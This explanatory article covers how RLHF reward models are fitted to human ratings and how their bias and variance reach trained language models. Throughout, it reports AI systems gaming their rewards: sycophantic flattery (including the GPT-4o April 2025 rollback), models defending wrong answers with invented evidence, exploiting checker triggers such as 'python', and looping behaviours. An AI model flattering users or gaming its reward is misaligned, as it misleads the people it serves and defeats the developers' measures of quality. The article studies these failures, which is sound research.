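# Learned reward models as stand-ins for human satisfaction, and how their errors reach the trained policy

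## How a reward model is fitted to human ratings and used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot specify one in advance. Developers collect human judgements of a system's outputs and fit a reward model to them, which gives any output a numerical score. They then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) and ChatGPT made the method widely known, and developers have since used some version of it to train many of the leading language models.

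The reward model's score is an estimate. It is based on a limited number of judgements from people who disagree with one another, and the fitting process is partly random. A second reward model built in the same way would therefore score the same outputs somewhat differently, and the trained system depends on which one its developers used. How an error in the score reaches that system depends on what the score replaces and how training uses it.

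### Policies, outputs and rewards

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The assistant's reply is an output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply and draws one, and this probability distribution is its policy. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume there are only three possible replies. Half the time, the assistant gives a short correct answer (blot, cold water, wool detergent). It gives a fuller correct answer that also explains why to avoid hot water 30% of the time, and it recommends bleach, which destroys wool, the remaining 20% of the time.

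A reward is a number for how good an output is. The true reward, r*, measures how well a reply serves the person who asked. Suppose it is 1 for the short answer, 2 for the fuller one and 0 for the bleach. The policy's expected reward is the average of these rewards, weighted by each reply's probability: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1. Training shifts the probabilities to raise that average over many prompts.

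Nobody can compute r*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes this to the fact that people often cannot express their preferences. A formula can capture things a program can count, such as length or the presence of the word "detergent", but a system trained on such a formula will learn to satisfy the formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, make the same point about a robot that has to scramble an egg. If its reward is a simple function of its sensor readings, the robot will often maximise that function without doing what people want.

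Even the idea of one true reward assumes that all preferences can be quantified. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace this premise to Bentham and earlier, and note that a minority of economists reject it, partly because people also have preferences about their own preferences. Writing r* is a convenient way to define error and does not settle that dispute.

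Training produces too many replies for people to rate them all. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sampled two million outputs in a typical training run, while their raters supplied about 5,000 judgements for the easier tasks and 60,000 for summarisation. People therefore judge a small sample, and the reward model predicts how they would have judged the rest.

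### Fitting the score

The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Here r̂(x, y) denotes the score the reward model gives output y on prompt x.

If raters supply numbers, say from 1 to 5, the natural method is least squares, which chooses r̂ to minimize the sum of (r̂(x, y) − rating)². When three people rate the short answer 3, 4 and 5, the best score for that answer on its own is the mean, 4. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score thousands of answers, so it rarely matches each mean exactly, but it can also score answers that no one has rated.

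Most developers ask raters to compare outputs instead of scoring them. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. Christiano and colleagues used a simulated rater to try fitting reward models to comparisons and to scores. On simulated robots, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores by squared error, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

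To turn comparisons into scores one needs a rule that links the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer B to answer A depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(B) − r̂(A))))

In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the probability that one beats the other. A reward model should predict a probability because raters do not all make the same choice. When the researchers on Ziegler's team picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

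The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the fuller answer about the jumper 1.2 and the short one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the fuller answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%. If the rater does pick it, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and the fitting procedure widens the gap a little. If the rater picks the short answer, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and the procedure narrows the gap with a correction more than twice as large. Over many judgements of this pair, the gap settles where the predicted chance matches the share of raters who choose the fuller answer. If that share is 70%, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

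Adding 5 to both scores does not change the result of this calculation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, which leaves the zero point undetermined. Developers therefore set it by convention. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the outputs of the untrained system.

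Both methods take the human judgement as the thing to predict, whatever flaws it has as a measure of satisfaction.

### Training the policy against the score

With r̂ in hand, training puts it where r* should have been. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, state the premise: the preference data reflect an unknown ground-truth reward, and the hope is that raising the proxy will raise the truth as well. Developers do not rely on that hope alone. They usually maximise

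expected r̂ − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the policy it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart. It is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the output divided by π₀'s. The weight λ sets the price of drifting.

Without the penalty, the policy may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy within the range of outputs where r̂ is valid and preserves variety. In their tasks it also kept the text coherent, which mattered because they had asked raters only about style.

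This objective has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to work out how much reward any method can gain:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A constant added to every score cancels out, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave the zero point undetermined. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling all of them has the same effect as halving λ.

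Suppose the reward model happened to score the three jumper answers exactly right. The solution then looks like this:

| | Score r̂ | Starting policy | Solution, λ = 1 | Solution, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | 1 | 50% | 36% | 18% |
| Fuller correct answer | 2 | 30% | 59% | 81% |
| Bleach | 0 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected r̂ | | 1.10 | 1.53 | 1.80 |
| KL divergence from start | | 0 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

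A language model has too many possible replies to compute this table, so developers approximate it, usually with policy-gradient training. The current policy generates replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a parameter update makes replies with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. The cycle then repeats with new replies. The KL penalty is subtracted from each score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the most common algorithm for this, also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

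Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. The system draws n replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. With four draws and the scores above, the user gets the fuller answer whenever at least one draw produces it, which happens 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. Each question takes about n times the computing of a single reply. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the methods on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to the highest expected score possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it. Policy-gradient training may therefore fall well short of the exact solution.

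None of this shows whether r* rose along with r̂. To find out, researchers run experiments in which a known reference reward, often called the "gold" reward, substitutes for the true one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used the games' scores as the reference and generated simulated preferences from them. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human rater with a classifier of positive and negative reviews. They found that 20,000 to 60,000 simulated judgements were enough to train a policy nearly as well as direct access to the classifier did. Such experiments measure how faithfully the procedure recovers the reference, but not whether the reference resembles anything people want.

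### From telephone surveys to language models

The idea of predicting satisfaction and then optimising the prediction predates modern language models. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed *PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating telephone dialogue systems, such as train-timetable services. Users filled in a satisfaction survey after each call, and a linear regression predicted their satisfaction from whether the task had succeeded and how difficult the dialogue had been, measured for instance by repeated or corrected utterances. Once the regression was fitted, developers could predict satisfaction without collecting more surveys. Walker and colleagues warned against applying a fitted function to other systems or tasks without testing it. Later tests supported the warning. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), results were much better on one system's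 data than on another's, and the framework could not distinguish between different groups of users.

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker fitted a function to predict user satisfaction with ELVIS, a system that read out email over the phone, and then used the function as the reward in reinforcement learning. The data came from 219 dialogues with 73 users. The function explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction and gave speech-recognition accuracy twice the weight of whether users thought they had finished the task. Surprisingly, predicted satisfaction rose, other things equal, with the share of turns in which ELVIS announced that it had not understood, perhaps because people mind that less than a wrong guess.

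Six new users then tried the trained policy, and their mean satisfaction was 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, against 27.5 during data collection. With 18 test dialogues, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). ELVIS chose among scripted strategies that could all complete the task, so a reward function that missed most of the variance could do little harm.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks as both policy and reward model on simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. About 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no one had a reward function. On eight standard robotics tasks, training with 700 choices produced average results close to those from training on the real reward, but training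 on learned rewards tended to be "less stable and higher variance".

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it with 5,000 comparisons to continue stories in a given style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. They also trained models to summarise articles, but these learned mostly to copy whole sentences. Raters liked the copied summaries, possibly because their accuracy was quick to check. In 2022, InstructGPT used a reward model trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

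### Reward models in 2026

Developers now use fitted reward models alongside other sources of reward. For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program can check the answer or run the tests, and developers train on the result directly. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert describes it as the newest part of post-training, the stages that follow a language model's initial training on text, and RLHF as "just one piece" of post-training. The developers of DeepSeek's R1, the model that popularised the method, first ran large-scale training on checkable reasoning problems, then added preference reward models for general requests in a final mixed stage.

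Another alternative, direct preference optimisation (introduced in 2023), trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model, while aiming at the same KL-penalised objective. A generative reward model, or "LLM-as-a-judge", is a language model that reads the prompt and the reply and writes a verdict, from which the developers take a score or a choice. It can work from written instructions without new human ratings, but its verdict is still a stand-in for r*, as a fitted reward model's score is. No program can check whether the advice about the jumper was what the person needed, so the reward for that kind of quality still comes from human judgements or from a model's imitation of them.

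## What human ratings leave out of satisfaction

Someone who asks about a wine stain wants a clean jumper. Training works with a number: a reward model's guess at the rating a reader would give to some text about jumpers. Two more quantities lie between the jumper and the number, namely how satisfied the person is with the reply and what rating they give it. The error in the score is therefore the sum of three gaps:

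r̂ − r* = (satisfaction − r*) + (rating − satisfaction) + (r̂ − rating)

Putting all four on one scale is a simplification, but it separates errors that have different causes. Suppose the bleach reply is cheerful and well written. It does the person no good, so r* is 0, but they don't know that yet and are pleased with it (1.5). They rate it 1.8 out of politeness, and the reward model, which was trained on few examples about wool, predicts 1.6. The gaps are +1.5, +0.3 and −0.2, and collecting ten times as many ratings could remove only the last one.

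### Where the gaps open

When people cannot judge a reply, they can be satisfied with one that doesn't benefit them, such as a false answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Human approval rose while correctness hardly changed.

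Even a well-informed reader has to guess whether advice is good, because its results come later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, their well-being was no better than that of people who had only had a casual conversation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) instead measured well-being at the time and found it higher with a chatbot than with journaling, particularly on negative topics, but left open whether the effect lasts. A high rating given at the end of such a conversation may accurately reflect the person's satisfaction, but it doesn't measure how they fare over the following month.

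Ratings differ from satisfaction because giving a rating is a separate act. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's AI assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, often to end a conversation warmly. Someone who gets a jumper clean by following the assistant's advice may never go back to press the button, and Meta's training data counts that reply as 0, the same as a useless one. Paid ratings have a further problem because the raters judge answers to questions they did not ask.

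A reward model can also fail to reproduce the ratings themselves. Han and colleagues read the data and found that users gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct, as well as to friendly ones. But the reward model they fitted to those hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and gave high scores mostly to emotional language and farewells.

### Errors that more ratings do not remove

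Suppose a person mentions that they have always used bleach on wool, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that corrects them. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these ratings scores the agreeing reply ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher, even though the correction would satisfy the person more. More ratings would make the estimate more precise, but its sign would still be wrong. This error is a bias because it remains when developers repeat the fitting with fresh ratings of the same kind.

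Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it from the ratings to the trained policy. If a reward model gives higher scores on average to replies that endorse a false belief than to replies that correct it, even light training to raise that score makes endorsement more common. The effect nearly vanishes when the starting policy almost never endorses the belief, because training then has little to amplify. In the researchers' computational experiments, such reward gaps were common, and behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered.

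Raters judge a reply as they read it, when agreement is pleasant and any harm from it has yet to appear. Cheng, a Stanford researcher on sycophantic advice, worries that such advice will weaken people's social skills by sparing them friction that can be productive (Stanford University, 2026). This effect has not yet been established, and no rating of a single reply could confirm or refute it.

The preference for long replies is harder to call an error. Lamparth and colleagues cite several preference datasets in which raters tended to choose the longer reply, but also evidence that they did so partly because longer replies are more informative. The longer answer about the jumper, for example, is better because it adds the warning about hot water. The problem arises when training rewards length itself. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024)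 made word count the entire reward, and a separate reference reward rose for the first 1,000 training steps and then fell.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Kim and Seo cite a 2023 study in which crowd workers often chose based on surface properties such as conciseness and specificity, while experts attended to factuality and completeness. Lamparth and colleagues cite other studies in which raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and missed more factual errors in assertive text. Hiring more crowd workers gives a better estimate of crowd workers' preferences, which may still differ from those of experts.

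Developers often control quality by checking whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check cannot remove a bias caused by conditions the raters share. For example, if a whole team is rushing through a long batch, its members may agree closely on the wrong ratings.

### A length correction that passed its test

Length seems like the easiest bias to remove because it is easy to count. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that estimates how a reward model's score varies with length and removes that trend. Across five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 on a benchmark of general requests.

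The researchers then had each of the five reward models pick the best of 64 replies to every prompt, with and without the correction, and compared the picks using a length-adjusted win rate. The corrected picks won less than half the time for two reward models (48.7% and 48.2%) and slightly more than half for two others (50.4% and 51.2%), while the fifth showed no clear difference. On school mathematics problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of one reward model's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%.

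The 0.04 came from pooling replies to all the prompts, so it mixed long answers to essay questions with short answers to factual ones. Best-of-n compares only replies to the same prompt. Among those replies, the average strength of the correlation with length rose slightly after the correction, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three reward models that had favoured longer replies now favoured shorter ones. Most of the differences in win rate are small. A different correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations, improved the picks of four out of five reward models. Length bias can therefore be partly corrected, but the pooled correlation does not show whether a correction has worked.

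In one experiment, a model trained with a penalty on length scored lower on trivia but stated higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token (roughly, a word or part of a word), with four runs per setting. At the highest penalty, mean length was 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. Accuracy on trivia questions was 41% (with a wide margin, 29% to 52%), compared with 56%, while average stated confidence was 84%, compared with 80%. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged. The proposed explanation is that hedging takes words and reward models already give confident answers higher scores, but the experiment did not test that link directly.

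### Ratings that treat means as ends

Raters look ahead. Someone comparing two clips of a robot in front of a locked door will probably prefer the one in which it picks up the key, although a key is worth nothing except for what it opens. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, work out what can happen when a reward model takes such a preference at face value. They distinguish a state's reward, its worth in itself, from its value V, which also counts the reward that the best policy can go on to earn from there, measured against that policy's long-run average. A learned reward conflates the two if, apart from a shift and a change of scale,

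r̂ = (1 − w) r* + w V, with w above 0 and at most 1.

Their example has three states. Waiting earns 0 per step, preparing earns −1 and reaching the goal earns a large reward M. The agent can stay or move. Moving out of the waiting state succeeds only with a small probability ε. Moving on from preparation always reaches the goal, and the goal leads straight back to waiting.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or 0.19, per step, which is the best possible. If the reward model gives preparation +1 instead of −1, always moving scores 0.21 per step and preparing forever scores 1. The policy that maximises the score therefore never leaves the preparation state, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed w, however small, this happens once M is large enough and ε small enough.

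Ordinary reward learning can produce the conflation by accident. Suppose a person compares two single steps from the same state and chooses by the value of the state each one reaches. The standard fitting method assumes that the choice reflects reward alone. Given unlimited comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, so more data only brings the fit closer to V. In the three-state example, maximising this learned reward again earns −1, provided M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is barely more than 1 when ε is small.

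The theorem behind the severe outcome covers only one tiny environment, a particular model of human choice, and a policy that maximises the score exactly, with no KL penalty. With longer clips, the fitted model gives a blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. They concede that real reward models are unlikely to match their formula. Their most concrete evidence comes from the 2018 Atari experiments with learned rewards. In one game, an agent that had to use a ladder to reach a key stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

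Their example closest to a chatbot is a hypothetical AI therapist. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder partly by asking patients to resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the learned score rewards each short abstention, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist maximises its score by asking for short abstentions forever. This kind of loop can't arise when someone rates a single reply once. In that case, an accurate forecast by the rater of what the reply will lead to is exactly what one would want.

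*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who has mixed up two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward that seems correct to the supervisor sends the agent to the unsafe state. The supervisor wants the right outcome but is mistaken about how the switches work.

### Training on users' reactions

Since paid raters judge other people's questions by a developer's guidelines, an obvious remedy is to learn from the users themselves. Han and colleagues make the best case for this. They trained a reward model on a million replies from Meta's assistant, a tenth of which had received hearts from users, to predict whether a reply would get one. In a retrospective test on ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not directly trained to earn hearts, the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with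 the change in how often users gave hearts when they tried each version. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day also went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

Next, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The training reward for all three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety one, both fitted to expert annotators' comparisons. Only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

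| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart rate, change from baseline | Helpfulness score, change from baseline | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 9.7% result is only just significant (p = 0.034), and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though Meta randomised by user. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

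The replies became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear.

The reward model predicted hearts as intended, and training against it produced more of them. The error came from treating hearts as a measure of satisfaction, because a user who gives a heart at the end of a good conversation may not have wanted the conversation to end. The helpfulness figures are also reward-model scores, so the 16% drop is only an estimate of what users lost.

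Return visits are also an unreliable sign of benefit, because people may keep coming back to something without being better off. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The study was observational, so it cannot establish causation. It also lost nearly two thirds of its participants, though the researchers adjusted for the dropouts.

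### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

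In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that the update had combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the added signal.

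OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were talking about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and decided to release the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

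The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the update had added to training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings learns to flatter, and the flattery also raises its score in the test. The expert testers were useful because they judged something other than what the ratings measured.

User feedback still has value. OpenAI described it as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and paid raters can't know whether the advice worked when the user tried it. The problems are how few people react, when they react, and how strongly tone affects them. Han and colleagues kept the weight on heart reactions low and recommended using their predictor to screen new versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

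After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That addresses the right gap, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, can be much harder to model than a heart reaction. Whether someone returns two weeks later depends on much more than any one reply.

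## Why a reward model without bias still has variance

Even if a developer found a signal that tracked long-term satisfaction, each reading of it would be noisy. A reward model fitted to a limited number of readings could be wrong every time it was fitted, too high in one fitting and too low in the next, even if it were right on average.

### Bias, variance and squared error

Take one output on one prompt, and imagine that the developer fits the reward model many times, with new ratings, new raters and a new random seed each time. (The seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the training data.) The score from any one fitting is

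r̂ = r* + b + ε

The bias b is the average score over all the fittings minus the true reward. The random error ε is whatever remains in one particular fitting, so it averages zero. If E[ ] stands for the average over fittings, the expected squared error is

E[(r̂ − r*)²] = b² + 2b E[ε] + E[ε²] = b² + variance

The middle term is zero because ε averages zero, and E[ε²] is the reward-model variance.

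The standard bias-variance decomposition, as in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), has a third term for noise. This term appears when we compare a prediction with a new rating, because ratings have random variation that no prediction can remove. An error measured against r* has only the bias and variance terms.

More ratings of the same kind reduce the variance without changing the bias, so the equation does not require a trade-off between the two. A developer on a fixed budget may still face one, because expert raters might reduce the bias but cost more. The developer can then afford fewer ratings, which raises the variance.

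A hand-written rule can be biased and still have zero variance. For example, a rule that scores replies by word count always gives a 300-word reply a score of 300, however poorly word count matches what people want. Fitting a model to good ratings can remove that bias, but the scores then vary with which ratings the developer happened to collect.

### Two answers and three ways to compare them

Suppose answer A satisfies 70% of the people who ask a certain question and answer B satisfies 60%. If the true reward is the share of people satisfied, A's reward is 0.10 higher than B's. Rule 1, written by hand, always gives a gap of −0.05, which favours B, and Rule 2 always gives 0.25. We could instead estimate the gap by asking n people whether A satisfied them and n other people whether B did, then subtracting B's share from A's.

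This estimate has no bias. A single yes/no rating has variance p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a yes, so the variance is 0.21 for A and 0.24 for B. Averaging n ratings divides each variance by n. Because the two groups of people are separate, the variances add to 0.45/n.

| | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error | Favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 | always |
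| Rule 2 | +0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 | never |
| 20 ratings of each answer | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | about 25% of the time |
| 25 ratings of each answer | 0 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 | about 23% of the time |
| 100 ratings of each answer | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | about 7% of the time |

(The percentages come from a normal approximation, with a coin toss to settle ties.)

With 20 ratings of each answer, all three methods have the same expected squared error. Yet rule 1 always leads to the wrong choice, rule 2 never does, and the estimate does a quarter of the time. This is because squared error measures the size of a miss, while the choice between two answers depends only on the sign of the gap.

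The squared error can fall without any choice improving. Multiplying the 20-rating estimate by 0.3 introduces a bias of −0.07 but reduces the variance to about 0.002, so the expected squared error falls from 0.0225 to 0.0069. The choices stay the same because multiplying by 0.3 never changes the estimate's sign.

Extra noise can also improve choices. *Optimal Linear Combination of Classifiers* (2021) points out that bias and variance interact when the task is to pick a class, instead of adding up. Variation sometimes corrects the usual pick when it is wrong, but can only introduce mistakes when it is right. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.0225 to rule 1 doubles its expected squared error to 0.045, but the rule then favours the right answer 37% of the time instead of never. The same noise makes rule 2 wrong about 5% of the time.

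Neither a reward model's squared error nor the share of comparisons it gets right is enough to predict what training will do, because a policy trained with a KL penalty responds to the size of the reward gap between two responses as well as to which one scores higher.

The example treats the errors in the two scores as independent. A real reward model uses the same parameters for both answers, so a model that scores A too high will often score B too high, and the shared error cancels in the gap between the scores. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap would be about half as large. A constant added to every score cancels entirely, so anyone measuring reward-model variance has to remove such constants first.

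### What changes from one fitting to the next

Every rating in the example came from a different person, but paid raters judge many replies each. Suppose A and B are now two styles of answer, and ten raters each judge ten replies in each style, giving 100 ratings per style. If one rater's verdicts on the same style have a correlation of 0.2, and a rater's taste for one style is unrelated to their taste for the other, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what 100 separate people would give. The 100 ratings are then about as informative as 36 ratings from 36 people, and the chance of favouring the worse style rises from 7% to about 19%.

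The raters' tastes can count as variance or bias, depending on whether the developer would hire new raters for the next fitting. If each fitting uses a new team, any one team's tastes contribute to the variance. If the same ten people always do the work, the tastes they share affect every fitting and contribute to the bias. Liu and colleagues warn that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that leaving these differences out of the model can bias its estimate of the reward.

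The random seed matters because many settings of a network's parameters fit the same ratings about equally well. Two networks trained from different seeds can give similar scores to the answers people rated but different scores to answers nobody rated. More ratings narrow that difference only for answers the new ratings are informative about.

A rule has no variance only if it stays the same. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote reward functions for simulated tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door. Each function was a fixed rule, but asking the model again could produce a rather different one, so a method that starts by asking for a rule has variance even though the resulting rule has none.

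### Fresh noise and fixed error

The reward model scores replies many thousands of times during training, so it matters whether the error is new each time. Suppose the developer collected 25 new ratings of A and 25 of B whenever training compared the two. Each comparison would have a 23% chance of favouring B. But the average gap over 1,000 comparisons would have a standard deviation of only 0.004, so the errors would almost entirely cancel and training would favour A.

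A reward model fitted once to 25 ratings of each answer gives the same gap between the scores of A and B in all 1,000 comparisons. In the 23% of training runs where that gap has the wrong sign, every comparison pushes the policy towards B. The average gap over many runs would be close to the true one because the method has no bias, but the developer releases a policy from only one run.

Research on automatic checkers shows how much this difference can matter. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program or another model marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). Suppose the checker passes a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and fails a right one with probability ρ⁻, and nothing else about the answer affects the chance of error. The average reward is then

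ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

If both error rates are 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but right answers still earn more, so training should go in the same direction more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without the flips.

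Random errors aren't always this harmless. A Llama model in the same experiment collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When the number of training steps is fixed, slower learning also means a worse final policy.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on the output. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a correct checker to which they had added faults. Flipping a moderate share of the checker's verdicts at random mostly delayed learning. A fault that rejected right answers in a common format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

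Faults that accepted wrong answers did more damage. When the checker passed any output containing the word "python", models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", models mostly kept their correct reasoning and put the word in front, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because producing it brought too small an advantage.

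Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given the true reward, it is independent of the prompt and the output, and systematic if it is a function of them. Under this definition, the random error ε of a fitted reward model is systematic. Suppose one fitting happens to score answers that open with "Certainly" too high. That error persists throughout the training run, and the policy can learn to produce such answers. A new fitting might score them too low. The error is random across fittings but systematic within a run, so "random" alone is ambiguous.

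The comparison with checkers has limits. Egashira and colleagues built faults that gave full marks to worthless answers, whereas a reward model's chance errors vary in size and are often small, so there is no reason to expect a collapse like the one with "python". But in both cases, a policy can learn to exploit an error that stays the same.

Some rewards contain both bias and variance. A generative reward model that samples its written judgment may score the same reply 7 on one run and 8 on the next. Averaging the scores from several runs reduces this variance, but does not remove a bias toward confident prose that affects every run.

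### Whether fitting adds variance

In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) reduced variance by fitting a model of the reward. This contrasts with the argument so far, which suggests that a developer who fits a reward model accepts variance in exchange for less bias.

In one study of simulated robots and Atari games with noise in the reward at every step, agents fitted a model that predicts the reward from the situation, then trained on the prediction instead of the noisy reward. In the simplest case, the prediction is the average of N earlier rewards from the same situation, so its variance is var(r)/N, where var(r) is the variance of a single reward.

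Such an agent learns from a target r + γV, where V is the estimated value of the next state and γ discounts the future. Replacing r with the average of N rewards reduces the variance of the target by

(1 − 1/N) × (var(r) + 2 cov(r, γV))

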